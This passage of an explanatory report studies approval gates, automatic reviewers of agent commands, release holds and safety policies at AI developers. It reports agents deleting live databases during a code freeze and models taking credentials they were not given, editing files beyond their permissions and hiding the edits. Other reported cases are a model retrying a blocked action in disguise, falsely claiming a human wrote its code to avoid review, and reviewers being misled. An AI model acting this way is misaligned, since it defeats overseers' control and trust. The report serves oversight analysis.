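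| Columbia | Engineers asked for pictures | Analysis done, pictures not taken | Some |
| Starliner | Technical authorities had doubts | More analysis after governance stepped in | Strong |
| Citibank | None | All three approvals given | Little sign of it |
| Minot | None | Several skipped | Little sign of it |

In four of the five cases, people relied on a description that was wrong or left out something important. The senior managers in charge of Challenger's launch had readiness papers that never mentioned the O-ring problems, and Columbia's managers heard that the foam was harmless. Citibank's manager read that the principal was staying in the bank, and Minot's crews had an outdated schedule. In the fifth case, Starliner, managers knew about the thruster problems and argued over what to do. An AI agent's summary can also be wrong or incomplete, and it is more fluent than most descriptions.

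The remedies for the spaceflight cases would have done little at Citibank or Minot. An authority that can refuse waivers acts only when somebody requests one, and nobody at either place knew that anything was wrong. Better displays and physical barriers would have done little for Challenger, because the engineers had already found the danger and their managers overruled them. A company that gives AI agents access to its systems can fail in both ways, so it needs a way for people to raise objections without going through the launch team, and a check of what an agent's change will actually do.

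Waiting would have helped in some cases but not in others. Thiokol first suggested holding Challenger until noon or the afternoon, and a longer delay for warmer weather would have reduced the danger even if nobody had changed their mind. Citibank's staff found their error within a day, so an overnight hold might have saved the money if somebody had compared the total with the interest due. The overnight wait at Minot didn't help because nobody was assigned to check the warheads again while they sat under the wing.

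## Usage data and incidents from AI agents

Developers of AI agents can log how people answer each permission prompt, so unlike accident investigators, they can also count routine approvals. Anthropic has published such counts for its coding agent, Claude Code. The evidence on incidents is weaker because most of it comes from companies defending their products, employees who spoke to reporters anonymously, and users writing about their own losses.

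### Why people reject plans but approve commands

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

Anthropic hasn't tested why, but several differences between plans and permission prompts probably contribute. A plan usually arrives before the work starts and covers choices the user already has opinions about, such as which feature to build first. She can reject it with a sentence of explanation and may get a better plan. A permission prompt interrupts work she wants finished, and it often shows a command whose effects she would have to figure out. After dozens of harmless prompts, she expects this one to be harmless too.

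The two percentages also measure different things, because one plan can lead to many prompts. If a user has an independent 3% chance of refusing each prompt, the chance that she refuses at least one of 16 is 39%. The gap between plans and commands could be much smaller if measured per task.

Many users presumably reject a plan because they wanted something else, so the 39% doesn't show that they would notice a harmful step in one. Plans could still help on launch eve, when the engineer could ask the agent for one that names the file, the new text and how to undo the change. Approving that plan would protect the stored scores only if the software then stopped the agent from doing anything else.

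The approval rate may be rising. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put it at 93% in March 2026, five months before the 97% figure. If Anthropic measured both the same way, the refusal rate fell by more than half. Users may have become less careful, or newer models may propose fewer bad commands.

### Permissions granted in advance

Many commands run without a prompt because a Claude Code user can write a standing permission that approves every later command of a certain kind. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written one by hand for shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any command that runs a general-purpose programming language such as Python. The Python permission is nearly as broad as the first, because a Python program can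 delete files, send data or start other programs. If both percentages refer to all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a standing permission gave the agent almost unlimited authority.

A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. Heavy users account for more of the sessions, so the share of users who work this way may differ. At some point, 62% of users had either switched prompts off entirely or turned off future prompts for a shell command. The 97% therefore covers only commands that still triggered a prompt.

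With a standing permission, a user approves commands in advance. The user often grants it while annoyed by a harmless prompt, and it still applies months later when a harmful command comes along. People who build AI agents also grant broad permissions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of people using the coding agent Codex inside OpenAI allowed every command that began with "python". One had permanently approved a command that starts another copy of Codex without the usual restrictions.

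Anthropic's software ignores the broadest standing permissions while automatic review is on, so the commands they would have allowed go to the reviewer. These permissions apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. A company could instead make standing permissions expire.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared sessions where people approved the agent's commands with sessions in auto mode, where the classifier approves them. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from account holders who had agreed to let it use their data. An AI model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

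Harm that the user had not explicitly requested reached at least that severity in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Users chose their own mode, so the comparison was not randomised. Some may keep manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic recommends for high-stakes production changes. The manual sessions would then contain more serious harm even if both methods stopped it equally well. Some people in manual mode may also have had standing permissions that let most commands run without a prompt.

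Anthropic's percentages also can't give the risk per session, because they cover only flagged sessions and Anthropic doesn't say how many it flagged in each mode. Suppose people ran 10,000 sessions in each mode, and 50 in each contained serious harm, all of which the safety system flagged. If the system flagged 794 manual sessions in total and 2,083 automatic ones, 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged automatic ones would contain serious harm, although harm was equally common in both modes. This could happen if, for example, a blocked command made the system more likely to flag a session. The experiment with 1,053 testers is better evidence that the classifier catches more dangerous commands than people who click through prompts do, because every tester encountered one.

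### A second agent as the reviewer

OpenAI's Auto-review, released for Codex in April 2026, also answers most approval prompts in place of the user. When Codex asks to run a command outside its sandbox, a separate agent judges the request based on what the user wanted, the environment, the security policy and the likely effect. Trębacz and colleagues keep the two roles apart because OpenAI optimises the working agent to complete the task, which creates pressure to treat approval as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether the command should run. It explains refusals so that the working agent can look for a safer method, and the software stops the session after repeated refusals.

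Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewer approved | 713 |
| Reviewer denied, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Reviewer denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With Auto-review, the user answers three prompts instead of the 720 that manual approval would have required, and the reviewer has already objected to all three. She can give each one far more attention, but she can also overrule the reviewer out of impatience.

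These figures allow a rough estimate of how many harmful actions the reviewer misses. In OpenAI's tests, it denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went further than its user wanted. If all seven denials in the illustration were correct, and the reviewer caught real cases at the same rate, it missed about 0.75 harmful actions in 10,000. At that rate, a company whose agents take a million actions a day would let through about 75 harmful ones a day, or fewer if some of the denials were false alarms. But real cases may be harder to recognise than synthetic ones, and the estimate leaves out any harm inside the sandbox, where 93% of the actions ran without review.

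The reviewer also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that OpenAI's staff had approved. This mainly measures convenience, because staff may click through prompts without checking them, and a reviewer that agrees with them isn't necessarily safe.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security. In testing, they found cases where someone could mislead the reviewer into approving a command. They also don't claim it protects against a model that strategically hides its aims, because such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox.

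### What the classifier reads and misses

Anthropic's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the files the agent has opened. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision. In tests, the classifier did worse when it could read everything.

The classifier works in two stages. A quick first check blocks 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second check reviews the blocked actions and reduces the false alarms to 0.4%, but it also lets some harmful actions through. Anthropic tested both stages on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The first check alone missed 6.6% of them, and the two checks together missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two together could be between about 9% and 30%.

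In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The night before a launch, the classifier could similarly mistake an instruction to get the test working before nine for permission to write to the live system.

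Anthropic says that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of high-stakes infrastructure, yet people in the tester experiment let most of the dangerous commands through. Both findings can be right if people catch far more when they properly examine one important change than when they click through dozens of prompts. That is plausible, but Anthropic gives no miss rate for careful reviewers.

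### The Kiro outage

In December 2025, AWS had an outage after an AI agent made changes that did not need a second person's approval, which the company would normally require. The Financial Times reported it in *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (2026), based on conversations with Amazon employees. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro change a system that customers use. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions.

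Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI. It said the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one region, and that no customer had asked about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Neither account makes clear whether the engineer approved a prompt for the deletion or had turned such prompts off.

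Amazon employees told the Financial Times that another of the company's tools, Q Developer, had been involved in a separate outage. Amazon first said that this incident hadn't affected a customer-facing AWS service, then said it was entirely false that a second event had affected AWS.

The dispute over the December outage is mostly about which cause to name. Amazon accepts that AI tools were involved and that the engineer had too much access. Its remedies included mandatory peer review for production access, which is consistent with the employees' claim that nobody else had to approve the change. The two-person rule seems to have failed because it didn't cover the role the engineer was using.

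A person or an ordinary script with that role could have caused the same damage, as Amazon says, but an engineer typing the commands herself would have had more chances to notice what she was about to delete. A second approver might well have stopped this change too, since a request to delete a live system is as conspicuous as the wrong vial in the nursing experiment. The Stack pointed out that Amazon hadn't said who counted as a peer, or whether the new rule covered access by agents.

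### Amazon's retail outages

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon's shopping website had four severe incidents in one week in early March 2026. One kept customers from checking out for about six hours. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* lists reported losses of 120,000 orders in an outage on 2 March and 6.3 million in another on 5 March.

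A briefing note for an internal Amazon meeting on 10 March described a trend of incidents and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Roytburg reports that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

Amazon then reportedly began a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 of its most important retail systems. Engineers needed additional approvals to change these systems, which in effect created a temporary two-person rule. They also had to document each change and follow automated reliability checks. Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, called the policy "controlled friction".

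Amazon disputes much of this coverage. It says only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says its systems let the engineering team's error spread further than it should have.

Amazon also denies adding approval requirements for engineers who work with AI. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports this denial along with the claim that senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. The denial doesn't necessarily contradict the reports of a reset, because the reset applied to critical systems whether or not an engineer had used AI.

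Even by Amazon's account, an engineer acted on bad advice from an AI. A rule for AI-written code would not have covered the change, because a person made it. A rule based on the system's importance would have, but a second approver might still have missed the mistake if they had checked the advice against the same outdated wiki, which agreed with it.

The reports give no figures on whether the reset reduced outages. Any drop would be hard to attribute to the reset, because a week with four severe incidents is so unusual that the following months would probably have been quieter anyway.

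### A code freeze at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted the live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then wrote that a rollback wouldn't work, but Lemkin recovered the data.

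SaaStr says that Replit's agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters not to make changes. At the time, Replit kept test and live data in the same database, and its platform offered no way to enforce a freeze on changes. The agent later wrote that it had "panicked", but a model's later explanation is poor evidence of what caused its behaviour.

The Stack was sceptical of the story, noting that Lemkin hadn't published the full sequence of instructions, that "production" overstated the status of a quickly built test project, and that Replit's documentation already explained how to roll back changes. These are fair criticisms of how Lemkin used the tool, but they don't explain why an agent could delete a live database during a freeze.

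Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and began separating test databases from live ones within days. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the live database, though it can usually read a copy. Changes to the database's structure reach the live version only when the user publishes the application. The software first flags any change that could remove data, lets the user test the application on a copy, and waits for approval.

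### Stated rules and enforced rules

Lemkin's freeze existed only as an instruction to the agent. An instruction can make a violation less likely, and repeating it in capitals may help further, but neither makes a violation impossible. Even very reliable obedience may not be enough over a long task. An agent that follows a rule 99.9% of the time has a 63% chance of breaking it at least once in 1,000 occasions, if each occasion is independent.

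An agent cannot break an enforced rule. Replit's agent can no longer change the production database, whatever the user types or the agent concludes. This is like denying a release manager the power to waive a test, rather than relying on a promise never to waive one.

However, enforcement depends on somebody setting the right limit. At Amazon, the system correctly enforced the permissions of the engineer's role, but those permissions were too broad. An enforced rule can also have gaps. According to Replit's documentation, an application may be connected to a database outside Replit, and the restriction on the agent presumably doesn't apply there. SaaStr also doubted that a planning mode, which lets the agent discuss changes but not make them, would be a true freeze.

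Automatic reviewers combine the two approaches. The software won't run a command they block, but their decisions come from a model that can be wrong. Anthropic designed its classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside service. To go ahead, the user has to run the command herself or leave auto mode.

The company on the eve of its launch could tell its agents not to touch the stored test scores, and it should also give them credentials that can't change them. An agent could then misread its instructions, or misjudge the effect of its repair, without destroying the evidence for the release.

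### Incidents and changes since the summer of 2026

Agents with too much access have continued to delete valuable data. At the end of July, *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) described how Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for a test one. Backups restored only part of the data.

In October, an agent reportedly deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show weeks before its release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The agent had access to the production server and the backup system failed, so the editors had to re-edit the season from the raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor", not AI. As with Amazon's explanation, that may be true, but it doesn't settle whether the agent needed permission to delete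 the finished edit.

An agent can also do damage too quickly for a person watching it to intervene. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports an allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. Limits on access therefore have to be in place before the agent starts, along with a backup that it can't reach and that somebody has tried restoring.

These reports don't show how often agents cause such losses. Meanwhile, developers are asking people for fewer approvals. In October, Anthropic announced that automatic review, already the default in Claude Code, would become the default in most of its Claude apps for individuals and teams.

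Human review of finished code may be declining as well. *The Rollback Is the Product*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers, whose number of changes merged without any review rose by 31.3%. In a separate survey of 200 engineering leaders by the monitoring company New Relic, 94% rated AI-generated code as better than human-written code at the time of review, yet 78% reported more production incidents traceable to it. Reviewers may rate the code highly because it looks tidy, but teams may also have more incidents because they ship more code. As paddo points out, neither source links a reviewed change to its later failure.

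Haste can also cause failures when the AI has correctly found a problem. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that IT teams rushed to repair security flaws that AI had found, and that some repairs caused system failures in November. A long cooling-off period would be risky, because attackers could exploit the flaws during the wait. A team can often compromise by installing the repair on a few machines first and preparing a way to undo it before changing the rest.

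## How AI developers decide on releases and internal use

AI developers usually let their own staff use a new model well before customers get it, often through agents that can change the company's code and run its tests. Anthropic used to allow this as soon as tests during training suggested a version was ready. In February 2026 it required a wait before staff could use Claude Mythos Preview, because the model's abilities had grown so much during training.

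### A 24-hour hold before internal use

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the company kept the model out of agentic tools such as Claude Code for 24 hours while a small group tested it. Staff from three teams ran about a dozen checks in parallel. They replayed a week of prompts that employees had given to coding agents, and looked for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities. Security specialists tried to get it to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The staff combined their findings into one recommendation, which research leadership reviewed before lifting the restriction.

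This wait had much of what a useful hold needs. Specific teams had something new to examine, and the model stayed blocked until someone decided to unblock it. The checks found no coherent harmful aims, but they showed that the model sometimes claimed to have completed steps it hadn't, and that it was better than its predecessor at carrying out hidden side tasks without a monitor noticing. The recommendation was to go ahead, and staff got access on 24 February.

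The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, during monitored use. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, it shut down all similar evaluations for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. On several occasions it searched the memory of running programs and obtained credentials that Anthropic had chosen not to give it. In one case it found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, then kept the edits out of the change history.

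The last two were in effect privilege changes, but they were made without a request, so a procedure triggered by requests would not have started. Anthropic's classifier did block one such attempt, in which the model tried to start a process with extra permissions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then made a disguised second attempt, which was also blocked.

Anthropic later worked out why the 24 hours of checks had missed so much. The checks didn't test the model hard enough on long agentic tasks, partly because the company's automated auditor has difficulty simulating a very long session convincingly. A small group of testers also couldn't reproduce the variety of work that the whole company would give the model, and the short window encouraged them to look for blatant failures.

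Rare behaviour is hard to find in a day of testing. Anthropic saw the model break a rule and try to hide it in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. If the rate were one in 100,000, a test with 10,000 realistic interactions would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one case. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 300,000 interactions.

A longer hold with the same checks might not have found much more. Since the incidents emerged from ordinary work, it might have been better to open access in stages, starting with staff whose agents had narrow credentials and whose data had backups. Anthropic still thinks the hold was worthwhile and plans to repeat it, with rehearsals on earlier versions and more tests inside the real tools.

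### Fourteen days before capabilities research

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research meant to make future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called this an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which models build better models without human guidance.

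*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which is mostly about legislation, proposes that any US AI law include a wait of this kind, along with risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and a way to control the pace of development. The legally required wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend it substantially.

In Anthropic's own version, the company itself decides whether a model advances the frontier and whether a project counts as capabilities research, and it can end the experiment. Projects may be hard to classify, since a repair to the software that runs evaluations could help both safety and capabilities research. The wait restricts only one use of a new model. Staff could still give the model other work on internal systems, so this rule alone wouldn't have prevented most of the Mythos Preview incidents.

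Critics mostly object that the waits are too short. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it. Six waits of 14 days would delay that point by 84 days, and Häggström thinks the company should abandon the project instead. He also objects that Amodei would accept the longer waits only if competitors had to observe them too.

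The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more favourable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the group's median estimates of how far each measure would push back two milestones:

| Measure | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

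These figures are very uncertain. Those for the longer wait also rest on the generous assumptions that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Häggström gets a larger total by assuming that all progress stops during each wait, but in practice researchers would carry on with the previous model. Lifland wants a longer period but sees value in practising the technique, which seems right, since a company that has never delayed using a model won't know which teams will ask for exceptions.

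Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect model weights and improve alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). According to Lotz, no security incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The forecasters estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues, though they suspect this estimate is slightly too low.

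A delay can also help by giving people time to find problems, and a forecast of milestones doesn't measure that. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the first essay in the series, that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. The 14-day wait and the training delay are both much shorter. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that good safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but doubts that careful operations and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence.

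### A model that repairs its own tests

Extra time helps only if the evidence gathered during it is sound. The evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 was in doubt because the model had helped repair its own evaluations. Anthropic offered reassurance, but this relied partly on the results of those same evaluations.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model also gives a reason that isn't circular. Anthropic believes that models trained with its current methods are unlikely to have coherent, dangerous aims.

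A hypothetical example shows how much depends on that belief. Suppose there is a 1% chance before testing that a model has dangerous aims, and that sound tests would detect such a model 80% of the time and never flag a harmless one. A clean result then cuts the chance to 0.2%. If a dangerous model could avoid half of those detections by tampering with the tests, the chance would fall only to 0.6%. If it could avoid all of them, the chance would stay at 1%. Anthropic's conclusion could still be right, but the circularity makes it depend less on the tests and more on the initial estimate, which is much harder to check.

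Honest mistakes are probably the more common danger, since a model with no bad aims can still write a test that passes everything, and a hurried team may not notice. Two months after releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic said in its discussion of Mythos Preview that it had found oversights late in its evaluation process that had put it at risk of underestimating its models' abilities.

Mowshowitz thought the whole assessment of Opus 4.6 was too hurried, with only days for outside testers. *Claude Opus 4.6* also relays forecaster Peter Wildeford's concern that Claude models had done so much of the evaluating. Mowshowitz would probably have accepted the release after proper testing, so the objection was more to the process than to the model.

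The company in the launch-eve case could check a repaired test fairly easily by running it on an older model that is known to fail it. If the older model now passes, the repair has broken the test. Someone should choose that model without consulting the agent, and keep a copy of the test software from before the repair.

Anthropic has since asked its models to criticise the assessments too. According to AllThings.How, it gave a near-final draft of the alignment assessment for Claude Opus 4.7 to Mythos Preview, which wrote that staff had assembled it under time pressure and that some questions remained open. Anthropic broadly agreed. The criticism was useful but not independent, because the same company trained both models and any blind spot in its methods could affect both.

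Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists, among other shortcomings, a case in which Claude tried to claim that a human had written its code in order to avoid a second review. A company that requires extra approval for AI-written changes should therefore have its software record who made each change, rather than rely on the agent's word.

### What Anthropic promised about pausing

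Hurried testing matters most when the result decides whether a company must stop. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company would test each model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and withhold a model that was too risky until it had adequate safeguards.

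Anthropic had committed to this rule in advance, but it could also rewrite it. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4, the first model to need the stricter ASL-3 protections. The new version narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders. The change may have been reasonable, since defending against one's own expert staff is very hard. But a rule that a developer can change a week before it first applies gives little protection against deadline pressure. A 30-day notice period would have kept the old standard in force for that launch.

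Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its requirements if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar clause, which allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection.

Anthropic's February 2026 version changed more. It lists the company's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry in separate columns, which Anthropic explains by saying that a single developer can do only so much. TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) reported that the company had given up its promise not to train models without adequate safeguards. It now promises to delay development only if it believes both that it is ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. In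 exchange, Anthropic committed to publishing regular Risk Reports and giving its overall judgment of the danger, where it had previously focused on whether a model had crossed a particular threshold.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping unilaterally wouldn't help anyone while competitors raced ahead. If the most careful developer pauses, the least careful ones determine how fast the field moves. A very burdensome rule can also distort the evidence it depends on, because everyone involved has a reason to find that the model falls just short of the rule's threshold. Openly judging the risk to be low but uncertain may be more honest than straining to reach that finding.

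The counterargument is that the promise was meant to withstand competition. It was already clear in 2023 that Anthropic would have rivals. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also worried that without sharp thresholds, danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. That would closely resemble the drift Vaughan described at NASA.

Since the change, Anthropic has sometimes held back without any rule requiring it. It gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners because of the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws, and said that the policy hadn't required this. The six-week training delay was also voluntary. Both decisions required some sacrifice and are evidence of good intentions, but they don't show what the company would do if a pause threatened its competitive position.

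The Risk Reports must cover a model in internal use if Anthropic determines that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. But Anthropic makes that judgment when it knows least about the model. It published the first report on the day it opened Mythos Preview to its staff, and the most capable model in the report was Opus 4.6. Anthropic says it did not then know how much risk the early versions of Mythos Preview posed.

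### When developers shorten the tests

OpenAI has shortened testing to meet launch dates more than once. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed safety tests of its model GPT-4o into one week, and that staff had received invitations to the launch party before the tests began. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers of newer models had only days, whereas one tester of GPT-4 had about six months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

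OpenAI's reply has some merit, because a hundred automated tests can run in the time a person needs for one. But automation helps least with problems nobody has thought to test for, and Anthropic missed problems of that kind in its 24-hour window.

Later that April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse poor decisions. Some of its expert testers had said beforehand that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because the automated tests and a trial with users looked good. The testers' position was much like that of Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer, whose judgment the people in charge also didn't count as data. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, called the launch the wrong decision, and promised to let such concerns block a release even when the numbers looked good.

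OpenAI and Microsoft had a shared safety board that was supposed to approve major releases. In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 with some Bing users in India before the board had reviewed it. Microsoft first denied this to The New York Times, then confirmed it. As with the AWS outage, a second approval was required, but nothing enforced the requirement.

### Who can overrule the reviewers

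OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff, reviews the evidence on a model's dangerous abilities and the safeguards against them, but it can only make recommendations. Under the April 2025 framework, the chief executive or a person they designate makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI announced in 2024 that the committee could also delay a launch.

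The reviewers, as in Anthropic's review of Opus 4.6, advise a chief executive who is also responsible for revenue and launch dates. NASA's technical authority, by contrast, could refuse a waiver itself.

Leaving the decision to the chief executive makes one person accountable, and a panel that could veto any launch might come under pressure to be lenient. But a chief executive can easily override a recommendation quietly. The board's power to reverse the decision is of little use if its members learn of a disagreement only after the launch, or have to understand the evidence in an evening. Without giving the reviewers a veto, a company could require the chief executive to notify the board in writing before overruling them, and then to wait two days before the launch.

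### What outside evaluators can see and stop

Outside evaluators don't answer to the launch team, but they depend on the developer for access. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September 2026 models says that outside testers' findings contribute to the company's risk assessments and launch decisions. These testers can find things the company missed. One partner saw Mythos 5.1 use a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside the sandbox, and Anthropic rated the incident low-severity.

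That month Amodei promised that evaluators from organisations such as METR would work inside the company with much wider access, similar to an employee's. He wants them to report incidents, verify that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, and assess the training process as well as the finished model. They had started work by the end of November, and could presumably check whether the company is keeping to its 14-day wait.

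Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The comparison is useful but overstates the evaluators' authority, because the state backs a bank supervisor's objections, while the evaluators, as Amodei describes their role, have no power to stop a release. Amodei would give that power to the government, under a defined process that limits arbitrary decisions. Lifland agrees that the government should have it, but expects disputes over judgment calls however careful the process is, because the science of risk assessment is still immature.

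Investigations after an incident can go deeper than tests before a launch. In four cases, Claude models in cybersecurity tests were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, giving METR wide access that includes records from outside the period of the incidents. This matters because investigators who see only the records a company has selected can't tell whether it has found every case. Disclosures about behaviour in such tests led Anthropic to raise its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low".

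### When a reviewer runs out of time

Developers have to decide in advance what happens if a review isn't finished. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. Anthropic followed this rule in May 2025, when it applied the ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 although it had not established that the model needed them.

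The default had become harder to maintain by the time of Opus 4.6. The model's scores had roughly reached the cutoff below which Anthropic could simply rule out the next threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic ruled it out anyway, relying mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher. It also prepared the report on sabotage risks that the higher threshold would have required, partly acting as though the model had reached it. But Anthropic planned to publish the report shortly after the launch, too late for outside critics to influence the release decision.

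A developer can release a model even if an outside reviewer hasn't reached a conclusion about it. Apollo Research received an early version of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before the release. It saw no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model often said that someone seemed to be testing it, so its good behaviour proved little. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it decided that it couldn't learn much without substantial further experiments. Anthropic disclosed this and released the model on schedule.

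A reader skimming a list of outside testers could easily mistake an unfinished review for a favourable one. A company that wants reviews to affect its decisions should treat "no conclusion" as a refusal, at least for the question the reviewer was asked to answer, and schedule time for one extension. Otherwise a developer can avoid any reviewer's refusal by sending the model too late for the review to be finished.

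### OpenAI's dismissals

Outside evaluators also rely on employees willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

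The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute over the dismissals without seeing what the researchers shared and what their instructions were. Both sides could be partly right, since an employee can have a good reason to inform an evaluator and still break a confidentiality rule by doing so. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets, and an evaluator who leaked them would soon lose access everywhere. Whatever the facts, the dismissals may lead some other employees to tell evaluators less than they are allowed to. Developers could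 reduce that risk by writing down what staff may tell evaluators without asking permission, and by letting someone outside the management chain decide disputed cases before anyone is punished.

### A two-person rule in European law

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act sets a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover decisions to release AI systems, or systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as the face scan that unlocks a phone.

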